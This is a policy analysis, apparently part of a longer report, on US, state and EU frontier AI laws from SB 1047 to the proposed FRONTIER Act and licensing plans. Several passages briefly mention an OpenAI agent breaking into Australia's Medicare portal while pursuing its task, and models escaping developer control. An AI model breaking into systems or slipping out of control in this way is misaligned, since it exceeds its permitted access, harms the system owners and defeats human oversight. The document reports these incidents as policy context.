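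### The sponsors and the stronger early version

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) lists three sponsoring groups. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the nonprofit that had published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed that statement. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive organization that wants the benefits of AI shared widely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, Economic Security California Action contributed the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who could not afford their own.

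The version that the committee considered in June was considerably stricter than the one that reached the governor. It would have set up a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to accredit auditors, and from 2028 a developer would have needed an auditor's certificate before using or releasing a model. It would also have required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, a rule about market structure that had little to do with catastrophe. The committee correctly insisted that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime", since no official would have granted permission, but a developer without a certificate could not have released its model.

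### What Anthropic asked for

The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, before the serious bargaining began. In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) agreed that companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that the law should provide some. But it refused to support the bill as it stood, mainly because it let the state sue a company over the content of its protocol before anyone had suffered harm.

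Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. Its own leaders had spent months writing the company's framework, and the first product launch under it had still uncovered many ambiguities. It wanted companies to be free to write their own safety protocols and to share liability if a poor one led to a catastrophe. It also asked the legislature to remove the Frontier Model Division, the pricing rule and the checks on cloud customers, and to give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents.

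Wiener amended the bill on August 15 and said that he had taken Anthropic's concerns into account. The new version dropped the Division and the penalty for perjury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The amendments also removed the pricing rule and replaced the auditor's certificate with an annual report. Anthropic did not get everything it wanted. The bill kept the cloud checks, the 72-hour deadline, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models that would approve the state's rules for auditors.

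Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* calls the loss of early lawsuits the most significant amendment, and explains that the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. But the final text put that condition only on fines. The state could still ask a judge to stop any violation before harm was imminent, which Anthropic (2024) complained about in a second letter, on August 21.

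This bargaining is the episode's best evidence for critics of the misalignment framing. Anthropic told Newsom that companies were "currently better positioned than most other actors" to discover which precautions work, which is almost how the critics explain why the remedy ends up with the companies. The claim helped to remove a regulator and a certificate from the bill. But it did not depend on describing the danger as misalignment. Anthropic's letters were mostly about misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the same claim to superior knowledge would be just as useful to a company.

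### Who fought the bill and who backed it

After the amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that it was not certain. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI remained opposed, complaining that the changes placated a couple of leading companies while doing little for universities and open-source developers.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill outright. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that frontier models raise questions of national security and competition with China, which the federal government should handle. He thought states could usefully legislate on narrower matters such as biased hiring and deepfakes. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. Wiener was nearly right, because although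 Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the new board, he objected more to the state enforcing them than to what they required.

Kwon's preference for federal rules was also untested, because none of the three federal bills he said OpenAI supported was a substitute for the limits in SB 1047. The bills would have backed a government safety institute, widened access to research resources and promoted AI education.

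Meta had a more specific complaint, because it publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download and modify. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don’t exist" and of placing unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The burden was real, because a developer had to consider what other people might do to its model after release, which is much harder when it cannot take the model back. ThePrint reported that Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern.

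The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that the long letters from Meta, Microsoft and Google hardly mentioned the bill's whistleblower protections.

Investors worried more about startups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, predicted that the thresholds would soon catch small firms and that developers would leave California. LAist reported that more than 130 startup founders and the incubator Y Combinator warned that vague wording could "kill California tech". Some of these objections continued after the provisions behind them were gone. On September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained of liability "regardless of culpability", although the developer's central duty had become reasonable care, a test of fault, three weeks earlier.

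Academics disagreed as well. According to CalChamber (2024), Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that developers would stop sharing models if the law required them to be able to shut those models down, and that students and university researchers would suffer. The final bill limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled, but a cautious company might still have decided that sharing was not worth the legal risk. Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in the U.S. House also opposed the bill.

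On the other side, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill in September. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their strongest models could do severe harm. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) lists Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, among the signatories. Unions, more than 180 artists and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, also supported the bill, according to a supporter's list in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. The support from unions and artists weakens the idea that fear of catastrophe pushes other people's concerns aside, although the bill did nothing about pay or copyright.

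The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the amended text the next day by 30 to 9, according to the final counts in the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### Why Newsom said no

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to choosing which models to regulate by size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

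A wider law would answer the first objection, and a law about something else would answer the second. Newsom preferred the second approach and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

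Rules for high-risk settings work well when somebody has chosen the setting, as when a hospital buys a diagnostic system. But a person planning an attack will not register the use, and an agent can end up somewhere nobody intended. OpenAI had not deployed its agent in Australia's health system, so a rule that applied only to systems deployed there would have missed the Medicare breach.

### The motor and the laptop

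The computer scientist Andrew Ng had argued for regulating uses months earlier. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), he compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law held motor manufacturers liable for any harm done with their motors, he argued, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, so regulators should inspect products such as the blender instead. He cited Narayanan and Kapoor for the principle that safety is a property of applications, not models. He added that nobody knew how to stop people from removing an open model's safeguards, and that determined users could get around those of closed models too.

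This is a good argument against asking for a guarantee, and Ng was writing about an early version of the bill that came closer to asking for one. It is weaker against a duty of reasonable care, because a developer can be careful without being able to guarantee the result. The motor is also a poor comparison for the part of the bill about models that act with little supervision, because a motor does not act on its own.

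Ng also used only part of what Narayanan and Kapoor had proposed. They had called for compulsory misuse monitoring and outside testing, so someone who accepts their view of safety could support a good deal of outside regulation. Andreessen Horowitz went further than Ng and objected to rules on developers as such, because American technology law normally applies once a product reaches consumers.

In its July letter, Anthropic instead compared AI models with laptops. It argued that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, no court should blame the manufacturer, who could not have prevented it. But developers can in principle train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic concluded that whoever trains the model has a duty to look into catastrophic uses and take reasonable precautions. Here the belief that a model can be made safer supported holding its developer legally liable.

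The arguments in Sacramento were therefore almost the opposite of what critics of the misalignment framing would predict. People who thought much of the danger lay in the model wanted the state to be able to sue its developer, while the claim that safety is not a property of the model helped defeat an external constraint. Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (Ng, 2024) and repeated that the bill's basic mistake was to regulate technology instead of applications.

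### Other explanations for the veto

Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he left out of his message. By his count, California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Members of his own party in Congress had urged him to veto the bill, and several large employers had warned that businesses would leave the state. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws would not have applied to a federal bill, and the same companies might have split differently over one.

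Newsom's later conduct suggests that his objection to regulating large models was not absolute. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which also applies to models above a threshold of 10^26 operations. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that SB 53 left out the ban on release, the compulsory audits and the board. A group of experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto recommended an approach based on disclosure, so he may have been taking their advice. Anthropic endorsed the new bill before he signed it, and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

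## Do the frontier AI laws of 2025 and 2026 limit companies or codify their methods?

SB 53 set the pattern for later American laws. New York has since enacted the RAISE Act, Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and members of both parties in Congress have proposed a federal version. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a June draft of the federal bill closely followed the three state laws. All of them require large companies to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the government of serious incidents. The European Union had already set somewhat different duties for the largest general-purpose models.

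Critics of the misalignment framing say that the company's own tests end up defining success. SB 53 comes close to writing that into law, because it requires a company to write a framework, publish it and follow it. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards for any model that can break into a well-defended network. If tests find that ability and the company adds no safeguards, the attorney general can seek a fine. But the company can also rewrite the framework so that safeguards start at a higher level of ability, publish the new version with its reasons and follow that instead. American regulators have long treated privacy policies similarly, suing companies that break their own policies but leaving most of the content to them.

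### Five laws compared

The California, New York and Illinois laws differ mainly in their details. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* calls the differences between California's law and New York's modest. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

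| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | AI Act (EU) | FRONTIER Act (proposed, US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10^26 operations | Much the same | Much the same | Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Companies with a model trained with over 10^26 operations, in tiers by revenue and AI spending |
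| What they must publish | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Much the same | Much the same | A summary of training data; most risk documents go to the European Commission | Safety framework; a report on each new model; redacted audits |
| Who audits, and against what | Nobody | Nobody | An independent auditor, against the company's disclosures | The Commission can evaluate a model against the law | An auditor, against the company's framework; for the largest companies, also a licensed verifier who judges the framework |
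| Who can stop a dangerous release | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The Commission | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
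| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Not yet law; first frameworks due a year after passage |

The EU's law goes further than the state laws because it requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they have promised to. The Commission can test a model itself, ask for changes and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn from the European market. But most frontier companies follow a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025 after consulting the companies and many others. A company that signs the code writes its own framework and proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Commission's AI Office can challenge them. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show by other means that it complies.

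### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The federal bill would leave more of the judgment to people outside the company. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties depend on a company's finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion, which probably includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

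The heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a company that spent billions on research before selling anything would escape them. It would still have to report incidents and publish information about each model it released. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If companies found ways to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

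Large developers would write their own frameworks, as in California, and pay an auditor every year to check whether they had followed them. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee could not depend on the result. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not satisfy the law by following a framework that committed it to almost nothing.

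Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. An organization would get a license only if the Under Secretary found the benchmarks and methods it submitted adequate and found it independent of the AI industry. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, both for models used internally and for those released. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to state whether that response was adequate.

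The company would then no longer decide from its own tests whether it was safe enough. But it would still choose and pay the verifier, and the bill does not forbid replacing a strict verifier with a lenient one. The bill also sets no fine for simply rejecting a recommendation, though later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. A verifier could lose its license if models it had checked had inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the company had ignored the advice. That gives verifiers a reason to be candid. But they would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the license would be the main penalty they faced.

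### Benefits that outweigh risks

The bill would have verifiers apply an unusual standard, under which mitigation is acceptable if it is enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion in damage, an expected cost of $500 million. On a simple calculation, it would pass if its benefits were worth $1 billion. If they were worth $10 billion, it would still pass with a 10 percent chance of the same disaster. Engineers in safety-critical industries often set a maximum rate of dangerous failures instead, and that limit does not rise with the value of the product. The bill also leaves open whose benefits count. A model's users might enjoy most of them while people who had never used it bore the risk.

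The same definition could be very strict if applied by someone who thinks a model has even a small chance of causing human extinction, because few benefits would seem large enough to justify that risk. Verifiers would therefore have to estimate risks that experts disagree about enormously, often using information that the company supplied. A fixed limit on risk would require the same estimates, but a verifier could not offset a high one with an optimistic forecast of the benefits.

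### The power to stop a model

The bill's strongest external constraint is that the Secretary of Commerce could halt a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An incident counts only if a model helps with weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

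The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a full technical assessment. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The company could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. Anyone who willfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

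Escape from human control is one of the clearest forms of misalignment, and here it leads to a government order rather than a retraining run. The order would probably end with a fix inside the company, as the June order against Anthropic did, because the Secretary would have to describe any correction that could remove the danger.

The bill would also restrict the government. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes the emergency procedure as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president repeating the June order on that ground would have to follow the procedure and face a court. An order issued on other grounds might fall outside the procedure.

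These laws target disasters, but most AI incidents are smaller. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, and it requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. But it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition and sets a 72-hour deadline, but it does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that an agent still pursuing its assigned task was under control. Any report would also have gone to the government, as under SB 1047, and not to Services Australia.

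### The dispute over state laws

The Trump administration has tried for a year to override state AI laws without an act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts. In December 2025 an executive order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has that authority.

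Legal pressure can change a law without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department both filed suits over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered more than frontier models. In May 2026, before a ruling, the state replaced the act with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements.

Congress, unlike the president, clearly can override state law, so the wording of its bills matters more. The June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", in the sponsors' word. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,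 called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling. Under a federal floor, such as the minimum wage, states may set stricter rules, which a ceiling would forbid.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override. Leading House Democrats on AI said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Advocates who feared dangerous models again wanted more outside regulation than the bill offered. Some opposed it, even though it would have provided a good deal of outside regulation, because it would have prevented more.

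In July, the sponsors narrowed the override to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could keep laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary liability law, and laws that protect children from AI. In a reaction published by Capitol Releases, the advocate Nat Purser praised the narrower override and called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

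SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 deal mostly with disclosure, audits and incident reporting. The federal bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on those subjects, and a court might have to decide whether "new" exempts existing laws. If it doesn't, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules as soon as the bill passed, while companies would have another year to publish their first federal frameworks. Read literally, the override would prevent a state from demanding a stricter audit but perhaps not from banning the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done, because a ban falls outside the three subjects.

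The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Kelley reported in August that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new provisions on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

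By late November the bill was being rewritten for a House that Democrats will control from January. Trahan now proposes "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would stay in force. That would meet Carson's objection, although somebody would have to decide whether, for example, a state law with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but no audits protects people more. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

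### Whether binding a company to its own promises is enough

Some people want less regulation than the state laws impose. An opinion article in City Journal, for example, calls self-regulation the best prospect for sensible measures on AI. OpenAI has moved beyond that position. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised California, New York and Illinois for agreeing on published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and wrote that governments should make the critical decisions about frontier safety, "not solely" the companies. But he wanted states to stop there and leave "highly technical reviews" to federal experts who can see classified information.

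The case for framework laws is that if nobody knows the best safety practices, as Anthropic argued in 2024, a legislature that writes detailed rules may require the wrong ones and take years to correct them. Companies can revise a framework in weeks. In a June document from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the sponsors of the federal bill made a similar argument for private verifiers, saying they are more agile than a federal regulator.

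Publishing the frameworks also gives outsiders evidence they can use. Researchers can see that most frameworks set no threshold for discrimination, and a legislator who wants stricter rules can point to the most demanding one and ask why the others fall short. A binding promise is also better than a voluntary one. Before SB 53, a company that skipped a test it had promised to run risked little except embarrassment.

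Critics can answer that the law is only as strong as the promises companies make. SB 53 would not stop a company from dropping a pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to halt development. Fines may even encourage weaker promises, because it is much easier to show that a company missed a precise threshold than that it failed to provide "appropriate" safeguards. The federal bill's minimum requirements would help if the Under Secretary made them specific.

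The fines are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million is about 0.002 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president expected the company to spend on computing power in 2026. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines could reach $365 million over a year, and the EU's could be even larger for a company with Google's revenue. Even a small fine might matter to a company, because a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could drive away customers and staff.

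The argument about expertise is the strongest, but it supports framework laws best as a temporary measure. Officials who only check whether a company kept its commitments get little practice in judging whether those commitments were adequate. Governments can acquire that ability, and licensing verifiers would give the Commerce Department a reason to learn which tests work.

As with SB 1047, none of this depends on calling the danger misalignment. But the critics are right that the state laws let companies decide how strict their own frameworks are. When the first audits under SB 315 begin in 2028, a company that has fully complied with its framework should pass, even if the framework is weak.

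## Would licensing frontier models protect the largest companies?

Under most of the frontier laws of 2025 and 2026, a company may release a model unless someone intervenes. Under a licensing law, the company would have to get a public authority's permission first and could lose it later. No American law requires a license for a frontier model, and the June 2026 executive order rules out a mandatory one, so Congress would have to create the requirement. Licensing would give companies less control over releases than any disclosure law does. Opponents say it would also protect companies that already have licenses from competitors that don't.

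### How a license would work

Regulators have long licensed aircraft and drugs, and proposals for licensing AI include elements of both systems. The last column of the table combines features of several American proposals.

| Step | Airliner | Drug or vaccine | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Every new design | Every new product | Computation used in training, test scores or the developer's size |
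| Application | The manufacturer submits its design and a plan for proving it safe | The company submits laboratory and clinical studies, details of manufacture and a draft label | The developer submits its own test results, safeguards and security measures |
| Tests | Ground and flight tests | Trials that the company ran before applying, which officials review | Tests by the authority or by an approved evaluator |
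| Decision | A certificate for the design | Approval or refusal | Permission, refusal or a demand for changes |
| Conditions | Maintenance rules and operating limits | Approved uses and reports of side effects | Limits on who may use the model, monitoring and incident reports |
| Withdrawal | The regulator grounds the aircraft | The regulator cancels the approval | The authority orders the company to cut off access |

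Boeing's 737 MAX shows the strength and the weakness of such a system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. But the FAA had certified the 737 MAX after letting Boeing's employees do much of the certification work. If an AI regulator relied on developers in the same way, its licenses would be close to an in-house fix.

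AI models are also harder to license than aircraft, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a study of four kinds of AI regulation. A crash test imitates real car crashes, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer applies for a license. Developers also keep changing their models after release, so a regulator has to decide which changes need a new application. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has this problem with medical devices that contain AI. It has explored letting manufacturers describe some future changes in advance, so that one approval covers them.

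A regulator could avoid the problem of unknown uses by testing only for a few kinds of catastrophe. But then a model that discriminated against job applicants could still get a license.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should combine licensing with testing requirements before companies release their models, as DW reported in *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Senator Lindsey Graham wanted "an agency that issues a license and can take it away", according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023).

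Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere developed the idea that summer in a paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*. According to Guha and colleagues, the paper compared frontier models to drugs and suggested that a developer should need a license to deploy a sufficiently dangerous model widely. It said a license to train one might be necessary too, because somebody could steal the model before its release, or the developer might only use it privately. To get a training license, a developer might have to guard against theft and assess the risks beforehand. A training license could have covered the internal agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, but a license to release a model would not have.

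Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also proposed a licensing body in 2023. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced that September, is milder. Developers could not release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and handed over whatever the department requested, including the weights. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could still release a model that did badly. Within 360 days the department would recommend permanent rules to Congress, including licensing requirements. It would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization.

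Hawley and Blumenthal offer another counterexample to the idea that describing AI risk as misalignment leads people to favor fixes inside AI companies. They define loss of control to include a model that "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators", which describes misalignment without using the word, and they propose compulsory government testing in response. A much longer draft bill that Senator Blackburn's office published in 2026 includes a program with the same section headings.

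### What the companies proposed in 2026

Between June 2 and July 14, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier models. All three wanted outsiders to test the models and the United States to take the lead, as Constantin (2026) notes in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*. They disagreed about who should be able to stop a release.

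| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those trained with over 10^25 operations, if the company has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | "The most capable" models, without a fixed threshold | Those that reach set scores on benchmarks |
| Who tests | The company, then an independent evaluator | A government center before release, and certified assessors from time to time | A standards body working with federal agencies |
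| What happens if a model does badly | An agency can seek fines, a halt to further releases or limits on use | The center recommends changes and the company decides | Nothing binding at first; later the company cannot deploy it in the United States |
| Who pays for outside tests | Possibly the government or a common industry fund | Mainly the government | Mostly the industry |

Dario Amodei's plan for Anthropic sounds the strictest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse their release. He had favored disclosure laws while the risks were uncertain, but he thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had removed that uncertainty. The tests he proposed would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could make the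 other dangers worse.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes this as an agency that could block a release from its first day. The details that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay are less strict. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new design until the FAA has certified it, whereas the agency Anthropic proposes would look for violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that a model already in use poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also gives legislators the options of making the agency go to court for every remedy and forbidding it to act on its own view of the risk, and suggests that they might begin with a lighter version. Under some combinations of these options, a company would never need permission to release a model.

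In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asked Congress to require that the most capable models be tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before public release. The center would recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments", and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the tests would therefore be mandatory only to the extent that the center had the capacity to carry them out. It also warns that Congress could override the state laws long before the federal tests were ready.

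Altman was in Washington that week, urging Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval before release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. Three years earlier he had asked the Senate for licensing.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a testing body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This final stage is closer to a true license than anything in Anthropic's framework, although the industry would mostly fund the body that issued it. Hassabis also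 thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the companies if necessary.

Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whose companies the plan would regulate, praised it, as Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. Within days of his essay, the White House was reportedly reviewing a similar proposal.

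By September, OpenAI had moved closer to accepting outside control. Lehane called for shared safety standards for when companies should slow or stop development, but he did not say who would decide that a company had reached that point. He also promised to support serious bills that OpenAI would not have designed itself.

### Fixed costs and the point of entry

The best-known opponent of these plans is David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI. He calls an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licenses. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Sacks predicts long approval queues for models and an advantage for China, which would not accept the same limits. He accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic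 can easily follow, eliminating startups and open models.

The simplest argument that licensing would protect the largest companies is about fixed costs. Suppose, using an invented figure, that applications, evaluators and extra security cost every licensed developer $20 million a year, whatever its size.

| Company's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if everyone needs a license | Cost if companies below $500 million are exempt |
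|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0 |
| $499 million | 4% | 0 |
| $501 million | 4% | 4% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The smallest company would probably give up without an exemption. An exemption would let it pay nothing, but would move the barrier to the point where a company outgrows the exemption. The company with $501 million in revenue pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does, so its owners might keep revenue just below the line or sell the company to a competitor that already has a license.

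Still, $20 million is small beside the other costs of reaching the frontier, and a company without the money for a license would hardly have enough for the chips. Anthropic's threshold would also cover a company that had sold almost nothing but spent over $1 billion a year on AI research, and the license would cost that company less than 2 percent of its research budget.

Delay could do more damage than the cost of paperwork, which makes Sacks's warning about queues the stronger argument. A newcomer that spends $1 billion a year would spend about $82 million during a 30-day review. If the review lasted 10.1 months, the FDA's median for standard drug applications in 2018, it would spend about $840 million. Some of that would go toward its next model, but it would earn nothing from the one under review, while an established company could go on selling its previous model. A deadline would help,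 but if companies may release untested models once it passes, as OpenAI proposed, an understaffed regulator would let models through without testing them. The alternative is to pay for enough testers to finish reviews on time.

The choice of threshold also involves a trade-off between competition and safety. Hassabis would define a frontier model by its test scores, with no exemption for small companies. That makes sense for safety, because a model that can help build a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a company with 30 employees makes it. But a small company would become subject to the rules just as it caught up with the largest ones.

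In 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham instead proposed licenses only for dominant technology platforms. That would exempt every challenger, even one developing a major model, and Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT.

### Who writes the tests

Licensing would give companies that help write the tests an advantage over newcomers, because they would know what to prepare for. Hassabis would have frontier companies help develop the first tests, though he expects the standards body to build its own secret ones later.

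In July 2026 Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compared industry funding to the way companies pay the agencies that rate their debt, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by requiring public governors to outnumber industry governors, but a board can still lose its independence as its public members acquire conflicts of interest. Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for defining what counts as safe.

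The companies also have an advantage because they are drafting the proposals. They know their own routines best and are likely to recommend them, even when acting in good faith. For example, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described how OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before release. A law requiring six months of testing would have demanded little more of OpenAI, but it would have held back a competitor trying to catch up. None of the 2026 plans contains such a rule.

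Licensing would probably hurt developers of open models most, because they can't recall their models or keep users from removing the safeguards. Anthropic proposes letting the agency restrict access to a dangerous model already in use, and judging models with their safeguards in place. Both rules have a sensible safety purpose, but they favor companies that sell access to closed models, as Anthropic does.

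Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models, Lehane warned against turning frontier safety policy into a policy on open models, and Hassabis would give open-source developers seats on his board. None of them explains how the developer of a dangerous open model could meet a requirement to withdraw it. A license might also reduce the safety benefits of openness. Guha and colleagues note that outsiders have often found security flaws in software because they could inspect it.

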